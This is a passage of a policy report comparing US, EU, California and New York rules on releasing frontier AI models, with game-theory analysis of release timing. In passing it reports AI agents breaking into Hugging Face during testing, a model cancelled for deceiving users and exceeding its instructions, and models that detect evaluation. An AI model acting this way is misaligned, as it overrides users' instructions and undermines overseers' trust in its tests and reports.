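| When | Before release to trusted partners | Three days after the public launch | Between release to partners and release to the public |
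| Longest delay allowed | 30 days | No limit; it lasted 18 days | No limit; approval took 12 days |
| Could the developer refuse? | Yes | Not without defying a legal directive | In law, yes |

### Whether a developer can say no

The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank that often opposes Trump, calls the result a licensing system that is "voluntary" in name only. It argues that OpenAI agreed to the request two weeks after seeing what the government had done to Anthropic, and that every developer now negotiates under the same implied threat.

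No published evidence shows that officials threatened OpenAI, and the company had other reasons to cooperate. It had shared models with government testers since 2024, and in August it told the government, without being asked, that it planned to delay GPT-6 Astra. But Altman's post makes clear that OpenAI would have preferred a full launch. A company that refused such a request would risk losing a new product overnight and might not learn the grounds for days, which is a strong reason to agree even if nobody mentions the risk.

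Critics of regulation have reached the same view. Adam Thierer of the free-market R Street Institute described "a behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime" and expected it to be more arbitrary and burdensome than anything under Biden, as Nolan reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (2026).

In the June cases, developers had no standard to meet, no date for an answer and no decision they could contest. A formal licence would at least give them all three. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* argued on those grounds that the administration, after years of opposing licensing, had created "the worst version" of it.

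### The unpublished framework

A White House official said the agencies finished the framework on time, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). On 4 August, White House staff went through it with invited companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia. The administration then declined to publish it. Only participating companies may see the details, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026), so researchers, allied governments and uninvited developers have had to rely on leaks.

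According to Nolan's sources and the press reports she drew on, the framework covers closed models that have state-of-the-art capabilities and present a national security risk. A person familiar with the briefing told her the government had not clearly defined "state-of-the-art" or "national-security risk". Officials from several agencies conduct the review together. Developers should submit a model as close to its launch version as possible.

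Testing a nearly finished model makes the results more relevant, because further training can change how a model behaves. But by the time the government tests it, the developer's staff may have used the model for weeks, and the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face did so during internal testing. The reported rules for the review itself are stricter than the order's text suggests. The model must stay in a high-security environment that logs access in detail, and the company's own employees may make only limited use of it. If developers follow that rule, it will restrict internal use, which most earlier proposals for AI governance had neglected.

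The framework appears to leave out open-weight models. Axios reported before the August deadline that OpenAI and Anthropic had jointly asked the administration to cover all highly capable models, open or closed. Both mainly sell closed models and would benefit if rivals faced the same review, but their request is reasonable because review before release is most valuable for open weights, which nobody can recall. Kimi K2.7, which could find the flaws in the Amazon report, comes from Moonshot AI, one of the Chinese companies whose open releases worry US officials.

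A voluntary American process could hardly make a Chinese company submit its models. It could include American open-source developers, who are divided about whether exclusion helps them. Excluded developers avoid up to 30 days of review and may catch up with the leaders, but customers may come to prefer closed models that the government has examined. Stan (2026) noted in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that the August preview had largely left out open-source developers, and that a coalition from the left and right wanted the framework's text published.

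Pressure to publish the framework grew in September. On the 3rd, Hale (2026) reported in *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* that several agencies faced a lawsuit over its secrecy. A week later the text was still secret, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). It remained secret on 13 October, when Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress wrote in *The Many Open Questions* (2026) that outsiders still did not know which models the framework covered, who had read it, or whether a participating developer could still share its model with a foreign government. The last point matters to the UK's AI Security Institute, which also depends on early access.

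Google mentioned voluntary government testing when it restricted Gemini 4 Carbon for 13 days in the autumn. Without a published standard, outsiders can't judge whether 13 days was normal or whether the tests affected the timing.

### The case for government review

The government has information that no developer can get. The NSA studies foreign hackers and knows things about their methods and targets that it can't publish, so it may recognise that a model's new technique would defeat a defence that a power company relies on. Government officials also don't lose sales when a launch is delayed. Anthropic's withdrawal showed that the government can stop a release within hours, which an auditor or outside evaluator cannot do.

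The administration has presented its approach as cooperation with industry. It promises in the order's opening section not to stifle innovation with "overly burdensome regulation". During the shutdown David Sacks, a White House AI adviser, wrote that the administration wanted Anthropic to fix the problem and Fable to return "as soon as possible". Kevin Hassett, the president's chief economic adviser, had gone further in the spring and suggested vetting models "just like an FDA drug", according to a second essay in Just Security. Its author supported mandatory review and thought the order was a good foundation for it, because the order would give the government a benchmark for measuring when a model has crossed a dangerous threshold. The author considered it a weakness that nobody has to use the benchmark.

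There are good reasons to keep the benchmark itself secret. Developers could train on published questions, deliberately or not, and the scores would then mean little. Attackers might also learn working methods from the questions.

Those grounds do not extend to the rest of the framework, because an attacker would learn nothing useful from the length of the review, the officials responsible, the rules for choosing partners or the consequences of a bad result. The nonprofit Americans for Responsible Innovation objected that a rulebook meant to protect the public does not work if only the companies know what is in it. In October the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) likewise called for verifiable evidence instead of trust in institutions.

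### Equal treatment, appeals and the focus on hacking

Secrecy also makes it impossible to tell whether the government treats companies equally. Anthropic received a legal directive, while OpenAI received a request. The administration had been in a dispute with Anthropic since February, when the Defense Department began trying to designate it a "supply chain risk". Transformer wrote that it was hard to know whether officials had acted out of concern for safety or dislike of the company.

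Timing, rather than favouritism, may explain the difference. Fable 5 was already public, so officials who wanted to stop its use had to act against a released product, whereas OpenAI had come to them before its launch and a request was enough. The Center for American Progress concedes that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate, but is concerned that the same powers could be used for favouritism. In its hypothetical examples, a president favours a company in which his family has invested, or gives one political party early access to a model as a "trusted partner" and refuses the other. Published criteria would make such favouritism easier to detect and would let the administration rebut a false accusation.

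Anthropic objected to the procedure. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* recounts that Dario Amodei had called for mandatory testing by a qualified third party two days before the directive. On the night of the shutdown, the company repeated that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a process set out in law that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". It warned that if officials applied the standard of withdrawing models over a narrow jailbreak to every developer, nearly all new releases would halt, since no developer can yet rule out such jailbreaks.

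Martijn Rasser argues in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (2026) that the government has emergency export controls and private pressure, but no proportionate remedy for a small fault. In the Amazon case, officials could have asked for a better filter within a week while leaving the model running. A company that thinks a restriction is mistaken also has no established way to ask another official to review it, and Anthropic got its models back by negotiating with the department that had taken them away.

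Rep. Lori Trahan, who has co-sponsored a bill to create a civilian oversight system, wants to move review out of the security agencies altogether, to a place "where it can be seen and questioned". A civilian agency could more easily publish its rules and hear appeals, but it would still need the NSA's help with the classified part of the tests.

Moving the work would also make it easier to test for risks other than hacking. The order's benchmark measures only cyber capabilities, while Amodei's proposal also covered biological weapons, loss of control over AI systems and automated AI research. CAISI's agreements allow wider tests, and the framework reportedly refers to national security risks in general, so reviewers may examine more than the order requires. But the government formally starts from hacking ability when it decides which models to review. OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra in September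 because it deceived users and exceeded its instructions, and a cyber benchmark would not have measured either fault.

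## Laws that bind release decisions in Europe and the US states

US government review under the executive order is voluntary, and the framework behind it is secret. The European Union, California and New York, by contrast, have passed laws with published duties and fines. These laws require a developer to write down its own safety rules, follow them, and report what its tests found. None of them requires a developer to get a licence or pass an official test before it releases a model.

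### The EU AI Act and its Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act puts its heaviest duties for general-purpose models on developers of models with "systemic risk", meaning models so capable that a fault or misuse could do harm across the EU. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its developer used more than 10²⁵ basic calculations to train it. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that threshold, or of learning that it will. The Commission can therefore know about a model months before its release.

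Article 55 of the Act requires the developer to evaluate the model, including by attacking it to find weaknesses. The developer must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents without undue delay, and secure the model and the hardware it runs on. The Act does not set a passing standard for any of these duties.

In July 2025, the European Commission published a Code of Practice that details how developers can comply with the EU AI Act. Signing the Code is voluntary, but a developer that does not sign has to show compliance in some other way. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

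A developer that signs that chapter writes a safety framework that defines levels of risk and states which ones it will accept. It may release a model only if it judges the risks acceptable by that standard. It also writes a model report that describes the tests and safeguards and explains its reasons for releasing the model. The report must cover how the model "has been used and is expected to be used", including in building other models. Charnock and colleagues object that neither the Code nor California's law specifies what a developer should disclose about such internal use.

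The developer must give the report to the Commission's AI Office by the day of release. If it acts in good faith and provides a shorter interim report, it can deliver the full one up to 15 business days later. Officials may therefore not have read the case for releasing a model until customers have been using it for weeks. The developer must then update the report at least every six months for its most capable models, and the public gets at most a summary.

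The Code also requires independent outside evaluators, with two exceptions. A developer can skip them if the model is no riskier than a similar one that has already gone through the process, or if the developer looked for qualified evaluators early enough and found none. The second exception is reasonable while few organisations can do this work, but a developer that does not want outside evaluation has little reason to search hard.

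These duties can apply even when a developer restricts access, because the Act covers any supply of a model for use on the EU market in the course of business, whether paid or free. Anthropic's June expansion of access to Mythos Preview reportedly included organisations in Germany, which would probably have counted as such supply.

The duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission can now demand documents and test a model itself or through independent experts, with access to the source code if necessary. If its tests raise a serious and substantiated concern about systemic risk, it can require the developer to reduce that risk. It can also require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover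 or €15 million, whichever is higher, and developers can challenge fines in the EU's Court of Justice.

The Commission may hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer before it requires a measure. If the developer offers commitments during these talks, the Commission can make them legally binding. A developer that had promised to limit a model to vetted partners until it fixed a fault could then no longer drop that promise by editing its own policy.

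These powers work best on hosted models, since no order can recall open weights that people have already downloaded.

### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect in January 2026. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the text. The law covers developers that use more than 10²⁶ calculations to train a model, ten times the EU's threshold. Most of its duties apply only to "large" developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million.

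A large developer must publish a safety framework that describes how it approaches ten subjects, including capability thresholds, safeguards, outside testing, the security of unreleased weights, and the risks of using models inside the company. The framework must address "catastrophic" risks, which the law defines as those that could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The law sets no minimum standard for how a developer approaches each subject.

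The developer must publish a report by the day it deploys a new model. The report summarises the risk assessments, their results, how far outside evaluators took part, and what else the developer did to follow its framework. A system card that contains this information meets this requirement.

SB 53's definition of "deploy" suits staged release better than some developers' own policies do. Under the law, a developer deploys a model when it makes the model available to any third party, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate it. The report is therefore due when the first outside partners start using the model for their own work, but not when partners are only testing it. Anthropic's policy in April, by contrast, required it to discuss a much more capable model's risks only once it deployed the model "publicly". Project Glasswing's members were using Mythos Preview to find flaws in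 their own software, so the exception for development and evaluation would be hard to apply to them.

Every three months, the developer must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of its assessments of the risks from internal use. It may choose another reasonable schedule. These summaries are exempt from the state's public records law.

A developer must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. In most cases, an incident counts only if somebody is hurt or the harm is catastrophic. The exception is when a model, outside a test designed to provoke this, deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. The break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents would probably not have qualified, since it injured nobody and did far less than $1 billion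 in damage.

SB 53 also goes further than the voluntary system on redaction and whistleblowing. A developer may redact its published documents, but it must describe what kind of information it removed and why, and keep the full text for five years. The developer may not punish employees who work on these risks for telling the state's attorney general about a violation or a serious danger. If an employee sues and shows that the report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have dismissed the person anyway.

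### New York's RAISE Act

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 19 December 2025 on condition that the legislature amend it, and signed the amendment on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The act applies to models that a developer builds, deploys or operates in New York, so a Californian company with customers there has to comply.

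The legislature's original version, passed in June 2025, was stricter and would have forbidden a large developer to deploy a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Hochul objected that the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amendment removed the ban and brought the bill into line with California's law. Her objection was reasonable, since developers would have had to guess what a court would consider an "unreasonable risk" in a model that nobody had yet used. But the ban was also the only rule in either state that would have made some releases illegal.

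The remaining differences from California are modest. New York gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days in California. According to Davis Polk's *New York joins California*, a new office within New York's Department of Financial Services will administer the Act and enforce parts of it alongside the attorney general. An office that deals with AI developers all year is more likely to notice a thin report than an emergency agency with many other jobs. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* gives a maximum fine of $1 million per violation, while the governor's December 2025 announcement mentioned up to $3 million for repeat violations.

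| | EU AI Act and Code of Practice | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | Duties since August 2025, enforcement since 2 August 2026 | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Models covered | Presumed above 10²⁵ training calculations | Above 10²⁶; most duties only for developers with revenue over $500 million | Above 10²⁶; most duties only for large developers |
| Before release | Notify the Commission; evaluate the model; write a framework and a model report | Publish a framework; assess catastrophic risks as it describes | Publish a framework |
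| At release | Give the AI Office the model report, or an interim one | Publish a report on the risk assessments | Publish a report, much as in California |
| After release | Report serious incidents; update the model report | Report critical incidents within 15 days; send regular summaries on internal use | Report incidents within 72 hours |
| Who receives it | The Commission's AI Office; the public gets summaries | The public; the Office of Emergency Services | The public; the new state office |
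| Maximum fine | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, or possibly $3 million for repeat violations |
| Can anyone forbid the release? | No approval needed, but the Commission can restrict, withdraw or recall a model | No | No |

### What happens when a developer breaks its own framework

Under all three laws, the developer writes its own safety framework, which becomes a legal duty rather than a voluntary policy. Under SB 53, a large developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish its framework, and failing to comply with it is a violation in itself.

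Suppose a company promises in its framework that outside testers will attack a model's safeguards for 1,000 hours before any release. The company is in a hurry and releases the model after 600 hours.

1. The company has violated SB 53 on the day of release, whether or not the model harms anyone.
2. It must publish a report that day on how far outside evaluators were involved. If it claims 1,000 hours, the false statement is a second violation. If it admits to 600, it gives the attorney general the evidence.
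3. If the report is vague, an employee who worked on the tests can tell the attorney general and has legal protection against retaliation.
4. The attorney general decides whether to sue. Nobody else can sue for the penalty, including customers and competitors.
5. If the state wins, the court sets a fine according to how serious the violation was, up to $1 million for each one.

The model stays on sale throughout. SB 53 itself provides for court orders only to protect employees from retaliation, although other state laws still apply.

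A fine of $1 million is small for these companies. Even a developer with $500 million in annual revenue, the minimum to count as "large", takes in that much in less than 18 hours. The EU's maximum fine of 3% of revenue would be $1.5 billion for a company with revenue of $50 billion. In California, a lawsuit could still hurt a company because customers and investors would read about it, and a court's finding that the company broke its safety rules is harder to dismiss than a critic's accusation.

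Suppose the company instead lowers the 1,000 hours in its framework to 500 on 1 March, then releases the model on 2 March after 600 hours. SB 53 requires it to publish the new framework and a justification within 30 days, by 31 March. The company needs nobody's permission to make the change, and the law sets no standard for the justification. If the new framework is already in effect on 2 March, the release complies with it.

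The law does not settle which version applies during those 30 days. The attorney general could argue that the company had to follow the framework on its website, since the law requires it both to publish its framework and to comply with it. A company that pointed customers to the old text after changing the rule might also be making a misleading statement. But if the company published the weaker version on 1 March with an honest explanation, the state would have little basis for a case.

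SB 53 discourages the silent changes that Zhu found, because a large developer now has to justify every material one. However, the law does not require a copy with the edits marked, so a developer might still hide a specific cut behind a general explanation. The EU's Code calls for a changelog that describes how and why the framework changed, and the AI Office gets the full text within five business days. The most important difference is that the Commission can also judge the changed framework against the Act itself, so a European developer that lowered its own standard far enough could still be in breach.

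A company can also separate its legal duties from its public promises. In December 2025 Anthropic published a compliance framework for the California law and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy separate and voluntary. In February 2026 it dropped its pledge to pause, which was part of the voluntary policy.

A law that holds developers to their own commitments gives them a reason to promise less. A prosecutor can prove that a company broke a commitment to 1,000 hours of testing, but not that it broke one qualified by "as appropriate", wording that Stelling and colleagues found in most frameworks. California's legislature knowingly accepted some of this risk. Its stated aim was more transparency, and it wrote that safety would also depend on developers "taking due care". Publication still lets outsiders compare companies and embarrass those with the vaguest commitments.

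US medical device law gives the regulator a veto over release. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) describes how Food and Drug Administration reviewers examine the evidence before a device goes on sale and can withdraw their authorisation later. By early 2025 the agency had authorised over 1,250 devices that use AI, but most were narrow systems whose performance reviewers could still assess, and none used generative AI. Rost also argues that disclosure stops working well once a model can tell that it is being evaluated. This is a problem for all three AI laws, because an accurate report of misleading test results would satisfy them.

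### Late releases in the EU and UK

Developers sometimes argue that strict rules keep new models out of Europe. The best evidence on this is in *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, published by the research organisation GovAI, which covers 375 language model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic from June 2018 to May 2026. The researchers compared when each model became available in the United States, the EU and the UK, then used public sources to judge the most likely reason for any delay.

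About 11% of releases reached the EU later than the United States or not at all, compared with 7% for the UK. Meta delayed or withheld the most, about 26% of its releases in the EU and 15% in the UK. UK users never had to wait for the model that ranked highest on the Epoch Capabilities Index at the time. EU users waited once, for 71 days, for the web version of Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, although developers there had API access from the first day.

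The study counted 68 cases and tentatively attributed 56 of them, or 82%, mainly to regulation. In nine others the main cause was something else, such as a shortage of computing power or poor support for a language. The study apparently counted a model twice if it was late in both markets, since 11% and 7% of 375 add up to about 68. If so, regulation was the main cause of a delay in 56 of 750 possible cases, or about 7.5%.

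The attribution is the weakest part of the study. Companies rarely publish their reasons, and when they do, it is easier to blame a regulator than to admit that a product wasn't ready. The researchers called regulation the primary cause, but not necessarily the only one.

The rules that caused delays were mostly about data protection, especially the use of personal data for training. Models that handle images, audio or live video faced more barriers than text models. The EU and the UK have similar data protection laws, but the study found greater barriers in the EU, probably because its regulators enforced the law more aggressively and took longer to clarify how it applied to language models. Regulators can therefore reduce delays without weakening the law by explaining sooner what they expect.

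None of this measures how much a safety review would delay a release, because a privacy dispute over training data has little to do with whether a model can help someone attack a power grid. The study found no strong evidence that the AI Act had delayed any release, but the relevant duties applied during only ten months of the study period, and the Commission could not yet enforce them. Releases since August 2026 are the first that could show an effect.

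Delays also became less common. In the first five months of 2026, none of the four companies withheld a publicly released model from the EU or the UK. Restricted access, as with Mythos, and then the US export controls in June kept Europeans from some of the strongest models. The study concluded that American national security concerns might now be a greater barrier than European regulation.

### The Senate bill that one objection stopped

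Congress has not passed a law of this kind. On 29 September, the day six companies signed the Joint Commitment at the White House, Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat from Virginia, asked the Senate to pass one by unanimous consent. Unanimous consent skips the usual debate and fails if a single senator objects. Ted Cruz, a Republican from Texas who chairs the Commerce Committee, objected. The bill is called the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act of 2026 (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*).

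The bill described in Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026) would create an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department with the power to set enforceable technical standards and security controls. Developers would have to adopt safety plans and give the board access to each new frontier model at least 45 days before release. They would have 30 days to report a safety or security incident, or 72 hours if it posed an imminent threat to national security.

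The standards would set the bill apart from the state laws. If a board writes them, it can require 1,000 hours of testing, and the developer can't reduce that to 500. The 45-day period would also be compulsory, and it is longer than the executive order's 30 days.

Warner's earlier Secure AI Act was weaker. It would have given the National Security Agency access to a model 21 days before release, but King & Spalding's *From voluntary engagement to mandatory access* notes that developers would not have needed approval or had to fix anything the agency found. A bill text that the Office of Senator Warner (2026) published in July defined a frontier model by its ability, as built or after modification, to perform tasks that pose a serious risk to the country. That definition would cover a small but dangerous model below California's threshold of 10²⁶ calculations, though a developer might not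 know in advance whether the law covered its model.

Brian Schatz, a Democrat from Hawaii who co-sponsored the September bill, asked whether companies heading for record stock market listings would put safety ahead of shareholders' profits. Cruz replied that the bill gave the board and the Commerce Department too much authority and that he preferred a role for "independent judges". He also wanted federal standards to address the "patchwork" of state laws, and warned against legislating hastily.

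Cruz's objection is partly right. Anthropic had no established way to appeal against the Commerce Department's order in June, so a law that gives the same department more power should let someone independent review its decisions. But this is a reason to amend the bill, and Cruz had no alternative ready. He said he was working on a bill about catastrophic risk with John Thune, the Republican majority leader, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat. That same morning, Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that negotiations had stalled and that senators might not be able to introduce a bipartisan bill before the November elections.

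According to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, a mid-September draft from the stalled negotiations would have imposed a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models. In return, it would have overridden state AI laws.

Many safety advocates reject that exchange unless the federal rules are strong. On 16 September a coalition that included Consumer Reports and Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) asked Senate leaders to let the government, rather than the companies, set binding standards, and to leave states free to go further (ARI, 2026). ARI had similar complaints about the FRONTIER Act, a House bill. By its account, the bill would override state laws on catastrophic risk at once and permanently, while the private auditing market meant to replace them would take years to set up. The developer itself would still weigh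 the risks and benefits of releasing a high-risk model. SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it, so California's reporting requirements could end before anything replaced them.

Warner said on 1 October that he would keep pushing his bill, and Schatz wanted Congress to take up the issue in the weeks between the elections and the new year. By early December Congress had passed no such law. Any bill not passed before the current Congress ends in early January will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

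Their prospects are better in the next Congress. Democrats won both houses in November, so Cruz will lose his committee chair and Mike Johnson, who declined to commit to any legislation on the day of Warner's request, will lose his post as House Speaker. Some Republicans also favour compulsory testing, including Josh Hawley of Missouri, who called for it in the *Washington Post* on the day Cruz objected. Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026) cited a Quinnipiac poll in which 91% of Americans wanted safety guardrails for AI, though they may disagree about a 45-day wait.

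If a senator objects to a bill, as Cruz did, its supporters will normally need 60 of the Senate's 100 votes to end debate, and then President Trump's signature. On 29 September, reporters asked Trump why the public should trust technology leaders to regulate themselves, and he answered, "Because they're outstanding people."

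## Self-imposed and external control compared

Warner and Cruz disagreed about how much power a government should have over decisions developers now make themselves. A developer knows more about its model than any official, and can act on that knowledge the same day. But it loses money when it delays a release, and it can't make its rivals wait.

### Eight criteria

Most of the criteria in the table are simple questions, such as who can stop a release, but legitimacy and room for appeal need definitions. Rost offers usable ones. A decision is legitimate if whoever makes it gives reasons that the people it binds could reasonably accept. There is room for appeal if those people can challenge the decision and get it changed.

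| Criterion | Self-imposed control | External control | Which does better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of the model | OpenAI could rerun 54,000 of its employees' tasks on GPT-6 Astra | The UK's AI Security Institute found attacks that OpenAI's tests had missed | Self-imposed, though outsiders still find things |
| Speed | OpenAI restricted internal work on Astra within a day of suspecting it was Critical | The Commerce Department took Fable 5 offline within hours, but New York's RAISE Act takes effect 18 months after the legislature first passed it | Self-imposed, except in an emergency |
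| Incentive to find bad news | Anthropic left biological filters off its contractors' platforms for eleven months before noticing | The UK institute published its findings on Astra while OpenAI was selling it | External |
| Power to stop a release | OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra | The Commerce Department stopped Fable 5 against Anthropic's wishes | External, where the law gives the power |
| Coverage of rivals | Anthropic's six-week delay bound only Anthropic | SB 53 gives all large developers the same duties | External, within one jurisdiction |
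| Consistency | Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause | Officials sent Anthropic an order and OpenAI a request | Published law |
| Legitimacy | Anthropic declined to name 150 organisations it had chosen for early access | The White House kept its review framework secret, while California published its law | Published law |
| Room for appeal | OpenAI's board can reverse a release decision, but the public can't ask it to | Developers can challenge EU fines in court, but Anthropic had to negotiate with the department that had shut down its models | Published law |

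A model's developer knows the most about it but also has the most to lose from a bad test result, which gives it a reason to discount what it finds. Basu (2026) noted in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that OpenAI's executives reportedly brushed aside internal safety warnings.

Officials have the opposite bias. Voters will blame a regulator for a disaster it failed to prevent, but few will notice a useful model it delayed. That may help explain why the Commerce Department kept Fable 5 offline for 18 days over what seems to have been a minor jailbreak.

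A developer can stop its own release for any reason, but only a government can stop a developer that wants to go ahead. OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra because it was deceptive and exceeded its instructions. No American official had a clear legal power to block the release on those grounds.

Official discretion does about as badly as self-imposed control on consistency, legitimacy and the right to appeal. OpenAI said publicly that it had told the government who was taking part in the GPT-5.6 preview. But Gizmodo's *The Government Boot Is Coming Down on AI* relayed a report that Sam Altman had told staff that officials would approve access "customer by customer". If so, companies that wanted the model needed approval from officials who had published no standard for granting it. Fortune (2026) described the administration as restricting and releasing models that summer "with few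 rules or transparency".

Rost's comparison of six arrangements suggests that this problem will grow. Legitimacy and the ability to contest decisions suffered most consistently across them, while the power to correct a system depended more on how well the institution was designed. However, Rost was the only rater. The most capable models were also under the weakest arrangement, developers' voluntary commitments, so the comparison can't show whether capable models are hard to govern or whether developers have designed weak rules for themselves.

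### The competition problem

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) warned in September that commercial incentives could cause a "race to the bottom". Anthropic had already cited competition when it dropped its pledge to pause, a change that Transformer's *The end of voluntary pauses* called striking. *Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems* (Qi, 2026) reports that Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, said restraint by one company "wouldn't actually help anyone" if its rivals carried on.

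In a simple game, two developers that would both prefer to wait can both end up releasing. Each chooses to delay or release without knowing what the other will do. The numbers represent how much each outcome is worth to a developer and are only illustrative.

| | Developer B delays | Developer B releases |
|---|---|---|
| Developer A delays | 3 each | A gets 0, B gets 4 |
| Developer A releases | A gets 4, B gets 0 | 1 each |

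Suppose they play once. If B delays, A gets 4 by releasing and 3 by delaying. If B releases, A gets 1 by releasing and 0 by delaying. A does better by releasing either way, and so does B. Both therefore release and get 1 each, although each would have got 3 if both had delayed. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

If the same two developers meet again with every new generation of models, each can threaten to stop cooperating. Suppose they agree to delay release, a breach is detected with probability *p*, and after a detected breach both release without delay in every later round. Let *δ* be the weight a developer puts on the next round compared with this one. With a *δ* of 0.5, a payoff of 2 in the next round is worth 1 today, and the same payoff a round later is worth 0.5.

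1. A developer that breaks the agreement gains 1 now, because it gets 4 instead of 3.
2. If the other developer notices, the cheat loses 2 in every later round, because it gets 1 instead of 3.
3. Losing 2 in every later round costs 2*δ* + 2*δ*² + 2*δ*³ and so on, which adds up to 2*δ*/(1 − *δ*).
4. The breach comes to light only with probability *p*, so the expected loss is 2*pδ*/(1 − *δ*).
5. Delay holds if this loss is at least as large as the gain of 1. So 2*pδ* must be at least 1 − *δ*, which means that *δ* must be at least 1/(1 + 2*p*).

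If every breach is detected, the developers need a *δ* of only 0.33 to keep the agreement. They need 0.5 if half of breaches are detected, and 0.67 if a quarter are. If no breaches are detected, no developer that puts less weight on the next round than on this one will keep the agreement.

The weight a developer puts on the next round depends on its patience and on how likely it thinks the race is to remain undecided until then. A developer that sees a 40% chance that the current generation of models will decide the race can give the next round a weight of at most 0.6. At that weight, the agreement would fail if only one breach in four were detected. Developers who expect AI to improve itself rapidly have particular reason to think the current generation could be decisive.

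A public release is easy to notice, so *p* is high for an agreement about release dates. It is much lower for an agreement to pause training or to finish certain tests. OpenAI, for example, resumed training on 1 October and did not announce it for 22 days. Evaluators with permanent access inside a company could raise *p* if they were allowed to tell its rivals what they see.

An outside penalty can deter early release even if the developers face the choice only once. Releasing always earns a developer 1 more than delaying, so an expected penalty above 1 makes delay the better choice whatever the rival does. If the authority catches one breach in four, the penalty has to exceed 4, which is all a developer earns when it releases and its rival delays. SB 53's maximum fine of $1 million per violation is far below that level for a company with billions in revenue.

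This game has two developers, but real competition has more, and one that never agreed to delay, perhaps in China, gives the others a reason to release. A false alarm would end cooperation for good. The threat to end cooperation is also doubtful, because after a breach both companies would do better to forgive and start again. The payoffs include only what developers gain, not harm to the public, and the game doesn't specify whether developers use a delay to make their models safer.

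The game may overstate the payoff for releasing alone. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that customers, journalists and job candidates reward careful companies. He asks people who join Anthropic because of a safety practice to tell the companies they turned down, and says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. If such rewards cut the payoff for releasing alone from 4 to below 3, a developer that expected its rival to delay would delay too, without any threat. It would still release if it expected its rival to release.

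### Whether a compulsory wait lowers quality

Qi studied release timing in more detail and concluded that compulsory waiting periods make released models worse. In Qi's model, two developers work on AI systems that become better and safer with time, and whichever releases first gets the larger market share.

In Qi's numerical example, the first developer to release gets 70% of the market. The best release date for society is 2.64 units of time after work begins, when the system's quality is 0.93 on a scale from 0 to 1. A developer without rivals would release at 2.40. Two rivals would release at 0.38, when quality is 0.32, and by Qi's formula a third rival would bring the date forward to about 0.17.

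Qi then supposes that a developer must announce that its system is finished, stop working on it and wait before releasing it. The rivals now race to announce. With a compulsory wait of 0.19, according to Qi, they announce at 0.19 and release at 0.38. This is the same release date as before, but the system has had half the development time.

Qi's own formulas do not support this result. In them, a developer's payoff is the value of its system times its market share, discounted for the time until release. A compulsory wait reduces the payoffs from going first and going second by the same proportion, so it gives neither developer a reason to announce earlier. Both would announce at 0.38 and release at 0.57, later than before but with the same quality. Quality would fall if something else fixed the release date, such as an annual conference, because the wait would then reduce development time.

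The assumption that work stops at the announcement is also doubtful. Qi draws a comparison with drug approval, where a company can't reformulate a drug during the review. The comparison fits a model's weights fairly well but not the safeguards around it. Johnson reported that Anthropic held back new models in the autumn to improve the classifiers that catch misuse. Anthropic also added a classifier to Fable 5 during the June shutdown.

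Qi accepts that a wait improves quality if developers keep working during it, and puts their release at 0.57. But developers who can keep working after an announcement would announce sooner. They could start the wait at 0.19 and still release at 0.38 as planned, without losing anything.

| What happens during a wait of 0.19 | Announcement | Release | Quality at release |
|---|---|---|---|
| No compulsory wait | – | 0.38 | 0.32 |
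| Work stops, Qi's result | 0.19 | 0.38 | 0.17 |
| Work stops, timing recalculated from Qi's formulas | 0.38 | 0.57 | 0.32 |
| Work continues, Qi's result | 0.38 | 0.57 | 0.43 |
| Work continues and developers announce early | 0.19 | 0.38 | 0.32 |

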